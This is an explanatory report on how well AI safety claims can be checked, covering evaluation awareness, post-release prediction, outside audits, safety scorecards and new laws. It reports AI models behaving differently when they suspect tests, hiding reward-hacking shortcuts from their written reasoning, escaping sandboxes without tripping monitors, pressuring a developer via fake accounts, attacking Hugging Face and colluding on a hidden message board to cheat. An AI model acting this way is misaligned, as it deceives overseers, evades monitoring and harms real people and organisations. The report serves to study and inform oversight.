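In 96 per cent of cases in AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A good result means less if the model detects signs of a test, because a model that behaves well only when it detects them would get the same result. Suppose a tester thinks two kinds of model are equally likely. The first behaves the same everywhere and passes 95 per cent of the time. The second passes 95 per cent of the time when it detects signs of a test, but only 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't.

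- If the second kind never suspects a test, a pass raises the chance that the tester has the first kind from 50 to 76 per cent.
- If the second kind suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance only to 51 per cent.

The pass is now almost no help in telling these two kinds apart. But the chance doesn't fall below 50 per cent, so the pass isn't evidence that the model misbehaves elsewhere. It is still good evidence against faults that a model can't hide by trying harder, such as not knowing the right dose of a medicine. And a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way, as Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to.

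It would help to know how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in nearly every real task, any caution the suspicion caused would carry over to those tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a comparison for another model. Its developers count how often the model states that it is in a test, both in safety tests and in real traffic. They treat a much higher rate in the tests as a sign that the tests are unrealistic. They add that the count can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without stating it.

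Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for signs that they suspect a test without saying so. In 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a critique, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

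The direction matters because a model may behave worse when it treats a situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, on a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

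Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so belief in a simulation can't fully explain the attacks. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

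So a bad result is harder to dismiss than a good one. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better in this kind of exercise, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Running the same task with and without clues that it is a test would help settle the disagreement.

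### How a penalty hid the behaviour it was meant to stop

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that reasoning for bad intentions, either themselves or with another model. The check works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Google has published an example of how training can make the check unreliable.

Models in training sometimes find a shortcut that earns a good mark without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to fix a program so that it passes its tests might delete the tests. Developers can discourage this by penalising shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which such a penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

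According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words associated with shortcuts 61 per cent less often over the course of training. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

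If the features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, these figures can be put together. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model took more shortcuts than before, and the number that someone reading its reasoning would miss about quadrupled. Yet a developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61 per cent improvement, and one who counted the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a 10 per cent improvement.

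The penalty probably did make the model stop mentioning its shortcuts, because in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. It's less clear that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts. A model may find more of them the longer it trains, and the quoted passage doesn't say how many the comparison run had. The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

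The same thing could happen to any safeguard that developers judge by the text they use to detect problems. If a company trains a health chatbot never to admit that it is guessing, complaints about guesses may fall while the guesses continue. Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated but most didn't admit it when asked.

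Written reasoning may be becoming less informative even without such penalties. The AISI study found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

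Monitoring only a model's actions can also miss misbehaviour. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model), 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested the model with its safeguards turned off, so these figures don't describe the released product.

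### Predicting behaviour after release

The most direct way to judge a safety test is to record its predictions before the model is released, then compare them with how the model behaves afterward. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

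They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader counted how many of these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about using a tool. After the new model's release, the same grader counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with it.

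Williams and colleagues compared this with a more usual test, made up of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. The usual test was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The comparison covers only nine kinds of content and three releases, so at most 27 cases, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

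Difficult prompts can still show how a model fails in rare and dangerous situations, which a random sample of conversations may not contain. But they seem to be a poor guide to how common a problem will be.

The replayed conversations also gave fairly good estimates of the rates themselves. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the rate by the same amount. This mostly shows that the method can tell common problems from rare ones, because the correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were ten times too low.

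Simply assuming that misbehaviour rates would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well as forecasting them. Before the results came in, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat this assumption. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average, so the hypothesis failed. They did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption in 8 of 11 cases. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much, but a method that can warn of a change is still more useful than one that always predicts none.

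The worst forecast was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that worked slightly differently. Without those differences, the largest error would shrink to a factor of about 2.5.

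The replies showed signs that the model suspected a test about as often as real traffic did, and far less often than ordinary safety tests. That is a considerable advantage, given what AISI found. But the main study left out business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files, so its success rates may not apply to agents that work through long tasks with many tools. The same grader also marked both the predictions and the outcomes, so a kind of misbehaviour it can't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

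Outsiders could use a version of the method without OpenAI's private data. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

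## How much of what AI companies say about safety have outsiders checked?

Outsiders have checked only a small part of what AI companies say about safety. Most published scorecards rate what companies disclose or promise, without testing whether it is true. A few evaluators have worked inside the companies, but on terms the companies accepted. So far, laws have mostly required disclosure, though the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

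These claims are about the company more than its models. A company may say that it tested a model thoroughly, protects it from theft, or would stop work if the model became too dangerous. People can try a chatbot and judge it, however badly, but they can't check any of these claims by using it.

### From a company's word to an independent audit

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails the company uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. The table lists five kinds of evidence a company could offer for such a claim, from weakest to strongest.

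| Kind of evidence | What the company would provide | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An announcement that the guardrails would have worked | Outsiders have only the company's word |
| Published framework | Rules, published beforehand, on when the guardrails must be running | Staff may not have followed the rules |
| Disclosed test results | The share of the agents' actions that the guardrails flagged | The company may have left out unflattering tests |
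| Outside test, with access the developer chooses | A set of the agents' records for an evaluator to run through the guardrails | The set may not include the worst cases |
| Audit with independent access | Whatever records, settings and staff the auditor asks for | The auditor may make mistakes, or go easy on a client |

OpenAI's claim is at best a disclosed test result. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigated the attack. But Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explains that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

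*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues consider the lowest level the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. So no AI company has yet had an audit that could fully confirm its safety claims.

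### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data, the energy they used, or how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

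Changes in method probably explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit their own reports, which led the companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a low score can reflect how little effort a company put into reporting. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

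Transparency scores measure disclosure, so even a perfect score would not show that a company's AI is safe. A company can earn points for publishing the results of a safety test that its model failed. Wan and colleagues put both Anthropic and DeepSeek in the middle group for transparency, but the two companies were at opposite ends of a safety scorecard.

That scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to limit threats to humanity's survival. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and companies' survey answers that the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall scores of 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic, 2.28 (C) for OpenAI and 2.01 (C) for Google DeepMind. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failed.

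The best grade in any area was a B+, for sharing information. The best grade for existential safety, which includes companies' plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, was a D+. So the index's top companies seem to be better at telling people about risks than at having a convincing plan for the worst ones.

The top grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety assessments have changed only a little. In the 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top grade of C+, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article on Magzter. OpenAI later fell to a C, but this may mean very little, since its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

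The index covers more than disclosure, but it depends heavily on the experts' judgement. Each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. The panel includes the president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and academics who have warned publicly about AI. The experts work from documents and survey answers rather than inspecting the companies. eWeek points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

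### Have companies kept their promises to governments?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which presented them as a matter of "safety, security, and trust". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple, which signed last, scored 13.

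Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9 per cent, but only 17 is compatible with the individual scores they report.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. For example, a company may guard its weights well but not publish how, because the details would help a thief. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. Companies automatically got full marks for labelling AI-made images and audio if they didn't make any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its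 platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

A year after the first signings, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on safety research and on technical measures such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but less on information sharing and public reporting. These were brief replies to journalists, so they are closer to company statements than to checked results.

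At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a commitment that is easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will identify and limit severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. By late 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, hadn't published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

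Publishing a framework satisfies the promise even if the framework is weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. These criteria go well beyond what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. But a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could do much better by adopting existing practices.

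Vague wording is a bigger problem for anyone checking compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that writes that it "may consider" a pause doesn't break its commitment if it never pauses.

### What outside evaluators can and can't see

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its replies, much as ordinary users do. Companies' reports on new models sometimes didn't name the evaluators or explain their methods. Companies also often updated their systems without giving evaluators access to retest them.

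METR has had much better access than most outsiders. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see confidential information about how the companies use and monitor AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR doesn't think the agents could have made it very hard to stop.

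The companies had no right to approve this report, which METR describes as an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR is also frank about the limits of the exercise:

- A company could drop out at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR wouldn't have told the public. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a damaging private assessment, readers of the report wouldn't know.
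- Companies could remove confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer choosing between them would want exactly that.

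METR stands by its conclusions, and its other work shows it is willing to criticise companies that cooperate with it. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests. Reporting only that an outside evaluator agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

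The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows how much an outsider can find with limited access. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's introduction, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test.

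But the investigators saw only part of what happened. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records, and almost all their data came from one week in July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the breach of its systems continued after that week. The investigators didn't examine how far the breach went or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which removes one conflict of interest. But it still needs companies' goodwill, because they give it access to their models and let it use them for free in its research. A company that dislikes a report could decline to take part next time.

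Outsiders later went further and tried to break a guardrail. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally, and had found several new weaknesses. The test doesn't show whether the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have caught the Hugging Face attack, because those guardrails are separate from the internal monitor.

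### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the records mean, so a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 matters for outside checks. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

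The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, whose investigators OpenAI itself had brought in. He said that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, states that Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Chan, the letter also says that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

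The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee might break a genuine confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly because the evaluator's findings are embarrassing. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, such as security weaknesses and customers' data, but it could make its account easier to judge by publishing the policy and describing in general terms the information the researchers shared.

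The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The researchers write that their former colleagues no longer know what is allowed. If they are right, an employee who notices that METR has misread a record may decide it is safer to say nothing, leaving the mistake in METR's report. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that risk.

### Do the laws require disclosure or verification?

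Several new state laws turn parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. New York's similar RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to companies that develop the most advanced models and have yearly revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

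The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

| Law | Main requirements or powers | Disclosure or verification? |
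|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Undergo an independent audit every year | Verification |
| European Union, AI Act | Reduce serious risks and answer the Commission's questions; the Commission may evaluate models | Disclosure to the regulator, which can choose to verify |

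Disclosure laws can still help make claims true. Stelling and colleagues note that under SB 53, California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a framework is no longer just a promise. But it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the fine could encourage vaguer commitments, since a company that writes "we will pause if the model passes this test" risks a penalty it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing." Whistleblowers may report some violations, but the law doesn't require an auditor to look for them.

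How much the Illinois audits verify will depend on what auditors can see and on who chooses and pays them. An auditor who only compares a company's documents with its published framework might miss safeguards that don't work.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission is already using its powers to ask about two incidents from the summer of 2026. One is the attack on Hugging Face. The other, disclosed by Anthropic, involved a Claude model that reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their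 models.

The European Commission hasn't yet opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission was preparing to do so and might start that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or up to $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

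The AI Act may not cover these two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, while Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption applies, the Commission could check the models that companies sell but not the tests in which these agents escaped.

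### Is safety talk reputation management?

Critics charge that companies talk about safety mainly to protect their reputations, and there is some evidence for this. The *AI Safety Index* reports that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made pausing depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

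The transparency scores are also consistent with the charge. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one. A company that cared mostly about its image would behave this way, but a company with real secrets to protect might too.

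Defenders can reply that published frameworks give outsiders something to hold companies to, whatever the motive for publishing them. Reviewers could criticise the weakened pause promises only because the companies had put the earlier version in writing. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had written a risk report and shared some of the material behind it.

This reply is convincing only for specific claims. An outsider can check a claim like "We will not release a model that does X in test Y", even if a public relations department wrote it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding companies to account, because so much of the wording leaves decisions open. They also note that companies can revise a framework without explaining why, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update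 from a retreat.

The companies that disclose the most may also receive the harshest criticism. Anthropic's detailed risk report drew a detailed rebuttal, but METR would have had almost nothing to review if a company had published only two reassuring paragraphs. Unless customers or regulators penalise silence, companies that care about their reputation may learn to disclose less.

A company's motive matters only because it affects whether the company will keep a promise when doing so becomes expensive and nobody is watching. Anthropic lost a military contract because it kept its limits on military use, but it kept them publicly and gained customers in the following days. Like its main competitors, it has loosened its promise to pause. Neither case reveals much about what companies do in private, so people who want to know need an audit rather than a theory about motives.

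### Proposals for auditing AI companies

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors, with secure access to confidential information, to verify developers' safety and security claims and compare the developers' practices with relevant standards. They recommend the lowest of their assurance levels for advanced AI in general, and the second level soon for the leading companies. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

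They argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument. Greenblatt reports that the main model involved was an internal one, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. An audit limited to ChatGPT could have given OpenAI a good result while agents on its research computers were sharing ways to cheat.

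There are several obstacles:

- Companies fear leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on company premises under strict confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and potential buyers of companies already do.
- Auditors usually get paid by the companies they audit. In the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, auditors who depended on large clients failed to stop the fraud. The proposed remedies include publishing financial ties, limiting moves between auditing firms and AI companies, and setting up a public body to oversee auditors.
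- AI systems change quickly. A company can alter a filter or give a model a new tool the day after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.
- There are too few qualified auditors, and training many of them quickly could turn audits into box-ticking.
- Participation is mostly voluntary. Careful companies would pay for audits while careless ones saved the money, unless insurers, government buyers or the law required everyone to take part.

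The proposal's many authors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI companies' models and would probably get more work if audits became common. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend paying for independent checks on the quality of audits.

Audits might not give the public an accurate picture either. In finance, many people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. AI audits could be misunderstood in the same way. An auditor might confirm only that a company ran the safety tests it described, while customers who see the word "audited" conclude that the chatbot is safe to ask about their child's medicine.
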